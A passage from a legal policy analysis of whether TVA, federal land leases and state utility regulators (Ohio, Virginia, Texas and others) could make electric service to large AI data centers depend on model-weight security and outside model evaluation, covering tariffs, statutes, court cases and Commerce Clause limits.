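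Both commitments protected the grid. If TVA had asked for an evaluation of xAI's models and xAI had refused, TVA would have had to deny MLGW power for one of its customers, which it could not do under the obligation to serve as Lyash described it. An AI-safety duty would therefore be easier to impose through MLGW if it only delayed service or changed the terms.

In February 2026 the TVA board, which had a quorum for the first time in nearly a year, voted to sell power to xAI's Memphis data center, starting at 150 MW (WKMS, *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning*, 2026). On August 20 the board made a larger change, approving more than 100 MW for MZX Tech, the xAI affiliate that owns the land under Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), citing the Memphis Commercial Appeal, says MZX Tech will be a direct TVA customer and pay the new data center rate. The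 company also agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers it needed.

By December 1, Colossus 2 was connected to TVA's grid. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but that TVA did not confirm the figure. If Musk is right, TVA is now selling one AI company about twice the power the hypothetical campus uses, with no local utility in between. The company can still run the gas turbines whose air permits are in dispute, so losing TVA's power would not necessarily shut down the data center.

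A direct sale removes the obstacle that stopped FERC, because TVA is the retail seller to MZX Tech and must set the terms. MZX Tech also lacks the statutory preference that MLGW has as a public body, so TVA could more easily insist on terms the company disliked.

TVA would still have to write a condition that covered whoever trains the models. WKMS reports that xAI leased about 15% of its computing power to Anthropic, another AI developer. A contract that required MZX Tech to have its affiliates' models evaluated would not cover anything Anthropic ran there. TVA could fix this by requiring MZX Tech to impose the same terms on everyone who rented its computers.

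### Bonneville and the other federal dams

The Energy Department's four power marketing administrations sell electricity from federal dams. Bonneville serves the Pacific Northwest, Western covers much of the central and western United States, and Southwestern and Southeastern serve parts of the regions in their names. The administrations sell mainly to city utilities, other public bodies and cooperatives, because federal law gives those buyers preference. The Flood Control Act of 1944 also calls for the widest possible use of power from the dams it covers, at the lowest possible rates.

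Bonneville has the most detailed rules for large customers. Under the Northwest Power Act of 1980, a "new large single load" is generally a new or expanded facility that increases a utility's power needs by at least 10 average megawatts within 12 months. The hypothetical campus would need fifty times that much if it reached full power in its first year. A public utility serving the campus could not buy the power at Bonneville's cheapest firm rate. It would have to pay a rate that reflected the cost of new supply or get the power elsewhere.

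The same law bars Bonneville from selling directly to new industrial customers. It let Bonneville keep supplying existing ones, such as aluminum smelters, but a data center that opened today would almost certainly count as new, so Bonneville could not make the arrangement TVA made with MZX Tech. Bonneville could negotiate terms with the local utility, but that utility would have a strong claim to power under the preference rules and might object to conditions unrelated to the grid. Bonneville also owns much of the Northwest's high-voltage network, so it may have a say in how a campus connects even if someone else supplies the electricity.

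The other three agencies have little to offer a large developer. They sell a limited amount of hydropower through long-term contracts, and giving 500 MW to a private campus would usually mean taking it from customers Congress told them to favor. They also have no process like TVA's for approving very large customers individually.

### Two executive orders on federal land

President Biden tried to attach AI conditions to federal land in Executive Order 14141, which he signed in his last week in office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to identify at least three sites each, if possible, for frontier AI data centers. Before offering a site, the responsible Secretary had to determine that he had legal authority to lease it. Companies would then compete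 for the sites by submitting plans describing the training they intended to do and how they would protect it.

The order required lease terms on many subjects, including clean power and investors. Two of them closely resemble the hypothetical rule:

- **Model weights.** The company would have to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would cover model weights.
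- **Evaluation.** It would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, to help evaluate the national-security and other significant risks of its models.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site. It would therefore have applied to a model trained overseas and then run on federal land. A reliability standard could not cover models that broadly.

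The order was weaker than part (c) of the hypothetical rule in other ways. It required the company to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations," but did not require a model to pass the evaluations before release. The agencies also had to impose the terms only as far as their existing authority allowed. The order did not expand that authority, so each agency would have had to base the terms on its own leasing statute.

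President Trump revoked the order six months later and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which also offers federal land for data centers but has different priorities.

| Subject | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | At least three each from Defense and Energy, if possible | Sites that Interior and Energy identify, plus suitable military land |
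| Security | Federal standards covering facilities, data and model weights | "Security and force protection considerations" on military land |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Investors | Reporting, and limits on those who pose a security risk | No requirement |
| Electricity | New clean supply that matches the data center's use hour by hour | No clean-power requirement; support for gas, coal, nuclear and other equipment |

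The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said the earlier order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements." Revoking the order also removed its requirements for security standards and evaluation, though that explanation does not show that the administration objected to them.

Order 14318 did not remove the legal power behind Biden's terms. It cites the leasing statutes described above and says that it does not impair any authority the law gives an agency. The Defense Department could still ask a tenant to protect its model weights, and a later President could restore Biden's terms without going to Congress. But the next President can undo an executive order just as quickly.

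In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited proposals for land on five of its bases. Selecting a site does not secure a lease or a supply of electricity. Oak Ridge is unusual because it is in TVA's territory, so a developer there could lease federal land and also buy federal power.

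### A campus on a military base that buys local power

Suppose the developer moves the hypothetical campus to leased land on a military base in New Jersey. The campus remains in PJM and still buys 500 MW from an investor-owned utility. The military could put all three parts of the hypothetical rule into the lease. The case for the weights audit and the outside evaluation would rest on the leasing statute's reference to national defense.

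Even with the lease, New Jersey would still regulate the utility's rates and terms of service, and the state commission could require a large deposit that the lease did not mention. The military could not order the utility to stop selling to the campus just because the developer had failed an evaluation.

As a landowner, though, the military has another way to withhold power. The utility's line has to cross the base to reach the campus, so the utility needs an easement from the military. The military could refuse to grant one until the developer met the lease's terms. After granting the easement, it could cut off power this way only if it had reserved the right to withdraw it.

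A federal statute, 40 U.S.C. 591, bars federal agencies from spending their funds on electricity in a way that is inconsistent with state utility law, including state commission rulings and utilities' exclusive service territories. A military base in such a territory normally cannot buy from a cheaper supplier elsewhere if the state forbids it. The statute makes exceptions for certain energy-saving contracts, and for a military department whose local utility cannot or will not meet unusual reliability standards that national defense requires.

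The statute governs what agencies buy, so it does not cover a private tenant that pays for its own power. On most federal land, state law still applies to private companies unless it conflicts with federal law, so New Jersey's utility rules would usually apply to the tenant.

The military might try to avoid those rules by buying power itself and reselling it to the campus, but Section 591 would cover the military's purchase. A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 2686, lets the military sell electricity to customers on or near a base only if they cannot get it from another local source. A developer with a willing utility nearby would probably not qualify. The government could not use this arrangement just to replace the state's terms with its own.

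The Constitution lets Congress exercise exclusive authority over federal enclaves, land that the government acquires with a state's consent for forts and "other needful Buildings." State laws already in force at the time of acquisition can continue to apply, but the state generally cannot add new ones without Congress's permission. In *Paul v. United States* (1963), for example, the Supreme Court held that whether California could apply its minimum milk prices on military bases that were enclaves depended on whether the price rules existed when the government acquired the land.

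The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning to electricity in 1990. A cooperative argued that what is now section 591 required an Air Force base in South Dakota to follow the state's service territories. The court disagreed because the base was an enclave and Congress had not clearly given the state authority there.

A campus inside an enclave might therefore be exempt from state rules passed long after the base opened, such as a 2026 requirement for large loads. But the utility would still own lines and serve customers outside the base, where the state regulates it. New Jersey could argue that the sale happens at the boundary, and it is uncertain how a court would rule. Even if the state lost, FERC would not gain authority over the retail sale.

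Enclaves are also hard to identify. Most federal land is not an enclave, and since 1940 the government has gained exclusive authority over newly acquired land only by formally accepting that authority. Some bases combine parcels that the government acquired at different times and on different terms, so the developer would need to know which parcel the substation was on.

### How much of the industry these routes could cover

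No public count shows how much planned data center capacity would use federal land or power, but a rough estimate is possible. The Energy Department's estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 implies a US total of about 4,100 terawatt-hours. If that total grows to 4,600 by 2030, data centers would use about 440 to 700 terawatt-hours at their projected share of 9.5% to 15.3%. The increase since 2024 would equal 28 to 58 GW of new data centers running at full power all year, with a midpoint of 43 GW.

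TVA had 11 GW of requests from data centers in July 2025, according to WKMS's *TVA will consider a new electricity rate for data centers this week* (2026). Developers often abandon projects or ask several utilities to supply the same one, so the lower case below assumes that TVA serves a fifth of those requests and the higher case assumes half. The 1 GW figure for each Energy Department site is also an assumption.

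| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| TVA | 11 GW × 20% = 2.2 GW | 11 GW × 50% = 5.5 GW |
| Energy Department sites | 1 site × 1 GW = 1 GW | 4 sites × 1 GW = 4 GW |
| Total | 3.2 GW | 9.5 GW |
| Share of 43 GW | About 7% | About 22% |

With the ends of the national range instead of its middle, the result would run from 6% to 34%. The lower case is more plausible. WKMS reports that data centers made up 10% of TVA's load last year. TVA sells roughly 160 terawatt-hours a year, so data centers used about 16 terawatt-hours of its power, or 8% of the 2024 national figure. The higher case would require TVA's share of the industry to grow and all four federal sites to succeed by 2030. It may also count some capacity twice, since Oak Ridge could buy from TVA. Each gigawatt on a military base would add about two percentage points to either case.

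These figures assume developers would accept the conditions. A developer that objected to outside evaluation could leave TVA's territory or decline a federal lease, and build on private land in Virginia or Texas. The government would have the most influence over companies that needed a federal site's particular advantages or had already spent billions of dollars building beside a TVA line.

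## What states control, from retail service to on-site generation

A developer that declines a federal lease and builds on private land in Virginia or Texas is subject to state powers that FERC lacks. The state could include the hypothetical rule in the terms of the retail sale, because the limits that *EPSA* places on FERC would not apply. But some state bodies lack this power, and a developer may be able to get electricity without the utility, or from another state.

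### Who holds each power

In most of the country, state law gives each utility an exclusive service territory. A campus cannot buy from the utility next door, so it cannot avoid a condition in the local tariff without moving. More than a dozen states, including Ohio and Texas, let large customers choose their electricity supplier, but one local company still owns the wires. In those states, a condition would work better on delivery, because the campus could avoid a condition on one supplier's electricity by switching to another.

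The utility's duty to serve has limits. The customer must accept the terms in the tariff and may have to wait if the network is full. AEP Ohio, which serves central Ohio, temporarily stopped connecting new data centers because it needed to build more transmission lines. The state can also change the terms on which every utility serves.

State commissions approve retail tariffs. In states where utilities own power plants, the commission usually also decides whether a utility may build a new one, by granting or refusing a certificate of public convenience and necessity. The utility has to show that its customers need the plant and that the cost is reasonable. Where generation is competitive, state siting agencies focus more on land, air and water. A commission could refuse to certify a gas plant for a data center campus until the campus developer signed a long-term contract to pay for it. A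 certificate would be poorly suited to requiring AI model evaluations, because the utility holds the certificate and other customers may need the plant too.

Cities and counties control zoning under authority from the state. At least 81 had moratoria on data center development by August 2026, according to a National League of Cities database cited by Utility Dive (2026). A county can limit a campus's height, noise and traffic, but it would struggle to show that a software testing requirement has anything to do with land use. It has more freedom with tax abatements, which the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) lists among local officials' decisions. A county does not have to offer an abatement, so it could ask for a security audit in return.

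### Commissions and legislatures

A state commission, like FERC, has only the powers that its legislature or constitution gives it. Those powers usually concern reasonable rates and adequate, reliable service. *NAACP v. FPC* does not bind a state court interpreting a state statute, but a developer could use the same reasoning there to argue that the legislature created the commission to regulate utilities, not to judge AI models.

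Developers in Texas have raised a similar objection to a rule much closer to a commission's normal work. On July 9, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for data centers and cryptocurrency miners in ERCOT. Utility Dive reports that the Data Center Coalition argued the commission had no statutory authority to impose continuing operational duties on retail customers. An association of industrial customers added that its members, unlike companies that trade in the wholesale market, had never agreed to follow ERCOT's rules. Commission staff replied that the rules did not need explicit statutory authority because ERCOT could act under authority the commission delegated to it. A commission that tried to regulate model weights should expect much stronger opposition.

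A legislature can settle such a dispute by giving the commission the power. States have general power to protect their residents' health and safety, subject to the state and federal constitutions, so the legislature does not need a grant of authority from an older statute. California has used utility regulation for a social goal much like the one in *NAACP v. FPC*. In 1986 its legislature passed a law requiring large utilities to submit plans for buying more from businesses owned by women and minorities, and the state commission has administered the program since. A legislature could similarly tell its commission to require proof of an outside evaluation before a utility serves a large AI campus.

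The commission would probably need help from another agency to judge that proof. It could ask for a certificate from an approved evaluator, much as a utility asks for an electrical inspector's certificate before turning on power to a new house.

Many utilities owned by cities or by their own customers set their own terms, because many states exempt them from some or all commission regulation of rates. Silicon Valley Power, owned by the city of Santa Clara, California, serves 58 data centers in about 20 square miles. Its chief operating officer told Utility Dive that a data center that wants a faster connection and extra capacity must give the utility full control of the breaker that can disconnect it, a term he called "non-negotiable." A city council could try to add AI-safety terms in the same way, subject to state law. But in many small towns, one data center campus might use more power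 than all the other customers combined, and the council might be reluctant to lose it.

### Ohio and Virginia make large customers pay for what they reserve

Most of the new state rules address the risk that other customers will have to pay for equipment built for a data center whose operator uses less power than it requested or leaves early.

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) describes how the state dealt with this risk. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several energy suppliers backed one settlement, and AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed a rival one. On July 9, 2025, the commission adopted the second, with one change to the collateral rules, and told AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium.

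The tariff covers new data centers larger than 25 MW and, according to the law firm Vorys, existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. A data center can take up to four years to build up its demand and must then stay for at least eight more. Each month it pays for up to 85% of its contracted capacity even if it uses less, compared with 65% under the earlier tariff. This minimum applies to billing demand, the megawatts on which the utility bases its charges, not to the total energy used in the month. If the hypothetical campus contracted for 500 MW but needed only 200 MW, it would still pay as if it needed 425 MW. Developers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must also post more collateral.

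The Ohio order applies to data centers as an industry. In a passage quoted by the research institute EPRI, the commission found that they bring "industry-wide risks" that other types of customers do not. That finding helps a state that wants to treat data centers as a separate class. But the commission based it on evidence about grid costs, and would need different evidence to justify separate treatment based on what the computers do.

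The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued on November 25, created a rate schedule called GS-5 for Dominion's largest customers. The class is defined by electricity use, not industry, so a steel mill could qualify as well as a data center. A site must have a demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor, the ratio of average to peak use, of at least 75%. A campus that peaks at 500 MW and averages 450 MW has a load factor of 90%, which meets the requirement. If it averaged only 360 MW, its load factor would be 72% and it would not qualify.

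Customers that sign up on or after January 1, 2027, must commit to 14 years, including up to four years to build up their demand. The campus would pay for at least 425 MW of transmission and distribution (85%) and 300 MW of generation (60%). New customers owe the generation minimum even if they buy their electricity from a competing supplier, because Dominion has to plan in case they return. A customer that leaves early pays the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, unless Dominion can reassign the capacity.

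Collateral is $1.5 million per megawatt, or $750 million for the campus. A developer with excellent credit could reduce that by 70%, to $225 million. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year.

The commission had evidence that other customers were paying too much of the cost. A study of 2024 data found that Dominion earned a 6.28% return on the equipment serving the customers who will make up the GS-5 class, and 20.75% on the equipment serving the rest of their old class. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%. The commission postponed deciding how to divide transmission costs. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that took part in the case, criticized the commission for not making data centers pay for the lines that directly serve their campuses.

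### Texas adds duties for emergencies

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) addresses reliability as well as cost. It directs the state commission to set standards for new or expanded sites of more than 75 MW in ERCOT and allows it to choose a lower threshold. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it has rights to the land, and tell the utility about any similar request in Texas that might lead it to withdraw its current one.

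The commission proposed security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. That would have required the campus to put up $25 million, one-thirtieth of what Virginia requires before any reduction for good credit. The two amounts do not cover exactly the same risks, because Dominion, unlike the wires companies in ERCOT, also builds power plants for its customers.

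The law's emergency provisions would affect the campus in two ways:

- **Backup generation.** If the campus has backup generators that can meet at least half its demand but cannot export power to the grid, ERCOT can have the utility order it to run them or reduce its use. ERCOT must first use nearly all the services available in its market.
- **Controlled outages.** If ERCOT has to cut off customers to prevent a collapse, the utility must be able to cut the campus's demand too. This covers customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial loads and natural gas facilities.

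In February 2021, millions of Texas households lost power in a winter storm while nearby industrial plants kept running. Utility Dive describes the law as a way to prevent this from happening again. A separate voluntary program pays customers with at least 75 MW of demand to use less power when given 24 hours' notice.

Texas has therefore enacted much of what FERC stopped PJM from including in its tariff, because the Texas legislature has the authority over retail service that PJM lacked. The law also allows local differences, since the commission may not stop a city-owned utility or a cooperative from adding its own requirements.

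The ride-through rules of July 2026 come closest to part (a) of the hypothetical rule. ERCOT had recorded 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing load dropped off the system because of voltage or frequency changes. A data center that fails to ride through a qualifying event has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk to reliability, it can disconnect the site until the customer proves that the site complies.

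Compliance may be expensive. An industry representative told E&E News (*Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*) that her group's members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $250 million to $500 million for the campus. Although she opposes the rule, her estimate suggests that developers might accept a large expense to get power. A model evaluation would probably cost far less.

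### The Texas pause of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, and the state would deny connection to any that failed to comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

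ERCOT was considering about 474 GW of requests, more than five times its record peak demand, and 90% of them came from data centers. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) quotes the governor's aim of keeping the grid "stable and reliable." In his letter, the governor complained that some data centers had not answered a state survey about their water and power use.

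Batch Zero, the first group of sites that ERCOT planned to study together, included about 300 sites of at least 75 MW. The pause also held up 17 large projects, most of them data centers, that needed only ERCOT's final approval to switch on. Their combined demand would eventually reach about 6.6 GW, equal to the demand of 13 of the hypothetical campuses.

Abbott's audit also covered tax incentives, water and effects on neighborhoods, and ERCOT sent questions on community impact to sites as small as 25 MW. In September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centers. Through the audit, Texas used the threat of withholding a grid connection to get answers on subjects that have little to do with electricity. This is a useful precedent for a state that wants to ask about AI safety, although a governor's directive is weaker than a statute in a court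 challenge.

Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centers on hold until the legislature passed new laws. Texas has since resumed environmental permitting for data centers, after Abbott's office reported that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. That decision did not lift the separate hold on grid connections. ERCOT planned to deliver its full findings on December 10, for the commission to discuss a week later. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that some lawmakers have proposed ending tax breaks for data centers and making their agreements with cities public.

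### No state has tied power to AI safety

The conditions in these measures protect different people:

| Condition | Where | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum monthly payments | Ohio, Virginia | Other customers, from paying for equipment the data center reserved but does not use |
| Collateral | Ohio, Virginia, Texas | Other customers, if the developer fails or drops the project |
| Exit fees | Virginia | Other customers, if the data center leaves early |
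| Disclosure of duplicate requests | Texas | The accuracy of the state's forecasts |
| Running backup generators or reducing demand | Texas | Households and critical services in a shortage |
| Ride-through | Texas | The stability of the grid |
| Questions about water and neighborhoods | Texas | Communities near the site |

None of them concerns the security of model weights or the behavior of a model. No state commission or legislature is known to have made electric service depend on either.

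A state could still use the method Pennsylvania adopted in August 2026. Governor Josh Shapiro ordered the state's environmental agency to speed up reviews of data centers over 25 MW if their developers sign a binding agreement. The agreement requires them to pay the costs they impose on the grid and bring new power supply, including a share of firm clean power that rises to 32% by 2035. If developers do not sign, the state will not consider their applications until they have every local permit.

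Because developers choose whether to sign, the state can ask for things it might not be able to require through an air permit. Pennsylvania could add an outside evaluation of models to the list. A developer with plenty of time could refuse and still get its permits, but one in a hurry might agree because a year's delay can cost more than the evaluation.

### Supply that avoids the utility

A condition on retail service works only if the data center needs that service. Many planned data centers are meant to use on-site generation instead, although little of it was operating by mid-2026.

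A company that generates electricity for its own use generally does not become a public utility, because it sells nothing. If someone else owns the plant and sells the company the power, that owner can become one. In *PW Ventures v. Nichols* (1988), a company wanted to build a power plant in Florida for the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney and sell it the output. The Florida Supreme Court held that this sale would make the company a public utility. Florida's statute covered anyone who supplied electricity "to the public," and the court accepted the state utility commission's view that a single customer was enough. Otherwise, large customers could leave the utility one at a time, and the remaining customers would have to pay for the system it had already built.

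Other states have different rules for when selling power makes a company a utility. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a solar company could sell power from panels on a city building in Dubuque without becoming a utility. It weighed eight factors, including whether the company served the general public and whether its business needed public control. North Carolina's highest court ruled in 2018 that a nonprofit group acted as a utility when it sold solar power to one church. A developer may be able to avoid being treated as a utility by leasing the plant and running it for its own use.

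Suppose the developer hires a gas company to build 500 MW of turbines beside the campus and sell the campus all the power. In Florida, the gas company would need to become a regulated utility, and the existing utility's exclusive territory would be an obstacle. In Iowa, the company would have a better chance of being allowed to make the sale.

Some legislatures have removed the obstacle:

- **New Hampshire** passed a law in 2025, H.B. 672, that exempts electricity providers from most utility regulation if their systems do not connect to the grid.
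- **Utah**'s S.B. 132, also from 2025, lets new customers of at least 100 MW contract with private suppliers, including over a closed system separate from the utility's.
- **West Virginia**'s H.B. 2014 of 2025 allows special districts in which a private company can supply large data centers. The law also prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning rules to these projects.

If the campus moved into one of these systems, the state commission could no longer impose conditions through the tariff. In West Virginia, the county would also lose much of its influence. The standards in Texas's S.B. 6 apply to customers requesting an interconnection, so they would not cover a site that never requests one.

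A campus with no grid connection cannot disturb the grid during a voltage dip, so the state no longer needs it to comply with part (a) of the hypothetical rule. But its model weights are just as easy to steal, and its models are just as dangerous. The reasons for parts (b) and (c) would therefore remain, though a power-based condition could no longer enforce them.

Complete independence from the grid is expensive because the campus would need spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, a reliable supply of gas, and batteries or other equipment to handle sudden changes in demand. It would also still need air permits. Many developers may start early with on-site power and then want a grid connection, as xAI did with Colossus 2. A state could impose its conditions at that point, although the developer would already have trained models on the site.

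A legislature could also limit the exemption to campuses that pass a security audit and submit their models to evaluation, since it has no obligation to let private suppliers operate outside utility regulation. So far, states have offered the exemption to attract investment, as in New Hampshire, Utah and West Virginia.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Even a clear state statute has to satisfy the federal Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from that power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The *Attleboro* decision was based on this principle, known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

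The developer would probably argue that a state rule on model evaluation controls business in other states. If Virginia refused power to a campus until someone tested its models, the refusal would affect products used in all 50 states. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. California consumes about 13% of the country's pork and imports almost all of it, so the law mainly affected farmers in other states.

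The Court upheld the dismissal of the farmers' lawsuit. It rejected a rule that would make state laws nearly always invalid if their practical effect is to control business outside the state. Many ordinary state laws have such effects, and the farmers did not claim that California was favoring its own producers.

Virginia's position would be stronger than California's in one respect, because the campus it regulated would be in Virginia. It could treat the rule as a condition for running a very large industrial site in the state, regardless of who owned the site or where the customers lived.

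The farmers also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. They lost this argument too, but the justices disagreed about why. Three thought that judges had no way to weigh the cost of pork against the moral interests of California's voters. Others thought the farmers had not shown a large enough burden. Four would have let the case continue. A majority was unwilling to abandon this kind of balancing, so a developer could still bring the claim. It might argue that an evaluation delays a product worth billions of dollars nationwide while Virginians receive only a small part of the benefit. The state could answer that its residents would be among the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evidence of both the danger and the cost of testing would help.

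A state rule would be much more open to legal challenge if it favored local companies. In *Wyoming v. Oklahoma* (1992), the Court struck down a law that made certain Oklahoma power plants burn at least 10% Oklahoma coal. A rule that exempted developers headquartered in the state from evaluation would have the same defect. A mandatory version of Pennsylvania's demand that new power come from the local PJM zone might have it too, if its purpose was to protect local generators. The state could defend a location rule by showing that power from farther away could not reach the campus when lines were congested.

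A city-owned utility has an additional defense, because the dormant Commerce Clause generally does not restrict a state or city acting as a seller rather than a regulator. But in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), where Alaska sold its own timber on the condition that the buyer process it in the state, four justices concluded that a seller could not use its market position to regulate what a buyer later did in a different market. A city that sells power to the campus and tries to control how the developer releases its models would face the same argument. The city would need the seller's defense only if its condition would otherwise be unconstitutional.

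### Direct duties on AI developers

States can also regulate AI developers without regulating their electricity supply. California did this in 2025 with S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

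California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law covers the subjects of parts (b) and (c) but requires less. A developer must describe its security and disclose whether outsiders evaluated its model, but it does not have to pass a security audit or have an outside evaluation. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

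After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a structure similar to that of California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

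Illinois lawmakers proposed a stronger outside check in H.B. 3506, a 2025 bill that would require developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year to determine whether they had followed their own safety protocols. This is closer to part (b) than anything in the California or New York laws, although the audit would be only as demanding as the protocols each developer wrote. The AI laws that Illinois enacted in 2024 and 2025 cover particular uses, such as hiring and psychotherapy, rather than frontier models in general.

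These duties apply to the developer, not the building. If the developer of the hypothetical campus rents its computers from a cloud company, a utility tariff would apply to the cloud company, while California's law would apply to the developer. A developer that does business in California could not avoid the law by training its models in Texas or building its own power plant. The law's penalties are weak, however, because a company that earns billions of dollars might treat $1 million as a minor expense, while it could not ignore the loss of 500 MW.

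### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

States can regulate AI developers only as long as Congress does not preempt them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. In December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of certain federal broadband funds. The order does not displace any state law by itself, and the task force needs a legal ground for each challenge, such as the dormant Commerce Clause or a conflict with a federal statute. No federal statute had displaced the California or New York laws by October 2026.

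The order also directed the President's advisers to draft a law preempting state AI rules, but it barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. A federal law that followed this approach might preempt California's reporting duties but leave Virginia's control of electric service intact. A state might then be tempted to move its AI-safety rules into its utility tariffs.

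A court might not let Virginia require AI models to be evaluated before it allows them to receive power. California's ban on new reactors survived in *Pacific Gas and Electric* because the state's reason was economic, not radiological safety. A court that applied the same reasoning to a federal AI law would ask why Virginia required the evaluations. Virginia could give an economic reason for requiring $750 million in collateral, but it would have trouble finding one for testing whether a model helps people build weapons.

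### Local control and competition between states

There are good reasons to let states set different terms for electricity. States face different problems and can learn from them. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, must recover from a sudden loss of demand mostly on its own, while Virginia has an unusually dense cluster of data centers. States can also act first, as Ohio and Virginia did by adopting detailed cost rules before FERC issued its 2026 orders.

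Differences between regions' rules are harder to justify where the equipment is the same. Zahedi and colleagues found that California's grid operator expects a large load to stay connected for six seconds when voltage falls to 85% of normal, while the operators in Texas, the central states (MISO) and the Great Plains expect two seconds. Duke Energy, a utility in the Southeast and Midwest, limits changes in demand to 10 MW a minute, so a 500 MW campus would take 50 minutes to reach full power. Under MISO's limit of 30 MW a minute, it would take about 17. A company with campuses in several regions has to design for each set of rules.

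Uneven state rules do more damage to AI safety, because a model trained in a lenient state can harm people in a strict one. If Virginia alone required model evaluations, a developer could build in West Virginia, use its special districts and still sell the model to Virginians. Virginia would lose tax revenue and jobs without becoming safer. Officials know this, and many states have offered tax breaks to attract data centers. The backlash in Texas shows that voters can push officials to resist data centers, but voters have mostly objected to electric bills, water use and noise.

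States have the most influence after a developer has spent billions of dollars on buildings it cannot move, yet they often exempt existing customers from new rules. Virginia's contract and collateral terms cover only customers that sign agreements from 2027 on, which gives developers a reason to sign earlier. Exempting existing customers is fair to companies that invested under the old terms, and it makes sense for a rule about who pays for new lines. An AI-safety rule with the same exemption would not cover the campuses that are already training the most capable models.

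## What Congress could change and what it cannot order states to do

Congress could pass a national rule to stop developers from avoiding a strict state's conditions by building elsewhere. The division of electricity regulation between FERC and the states comes mostly from the Federal Power Act, so Congress could change it by passing another law. It could not use a law to override the constitutional ban on commandeering, which prevents Congress from ordering states to regulate on its behalf. Congress could therefore forbid a utility to power the hypothetical campus until the developer had passed an outside evaluation, but it could not order a state commission to impose that restriction.

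### How far the Commerce Clause reaches

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States." In 1935 Congress used only part of that power over electricity and left retail sales to the states. Mississippi later argued that retail service was too local for Congress to regulate, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). The Court accepted that some federal regulation of retail electricity sales was essential to protect interstate commerce, according to the case summary on Justia, a legal database. Even Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who thought much of the law in that case was unconstitutional for other reasons, agreed that the commerce power covered it.

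The Court has since set some limits on the commerce power. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity. In 2012 five justices concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Neither ruling would help the developer much, because the developer is building a very large industrial site, buying 500 MW and selling access to its models across the country. Running the campus on its own power plant with no grid connection would not change this much, since the developer would still buy chips and fuel and sell the same product.

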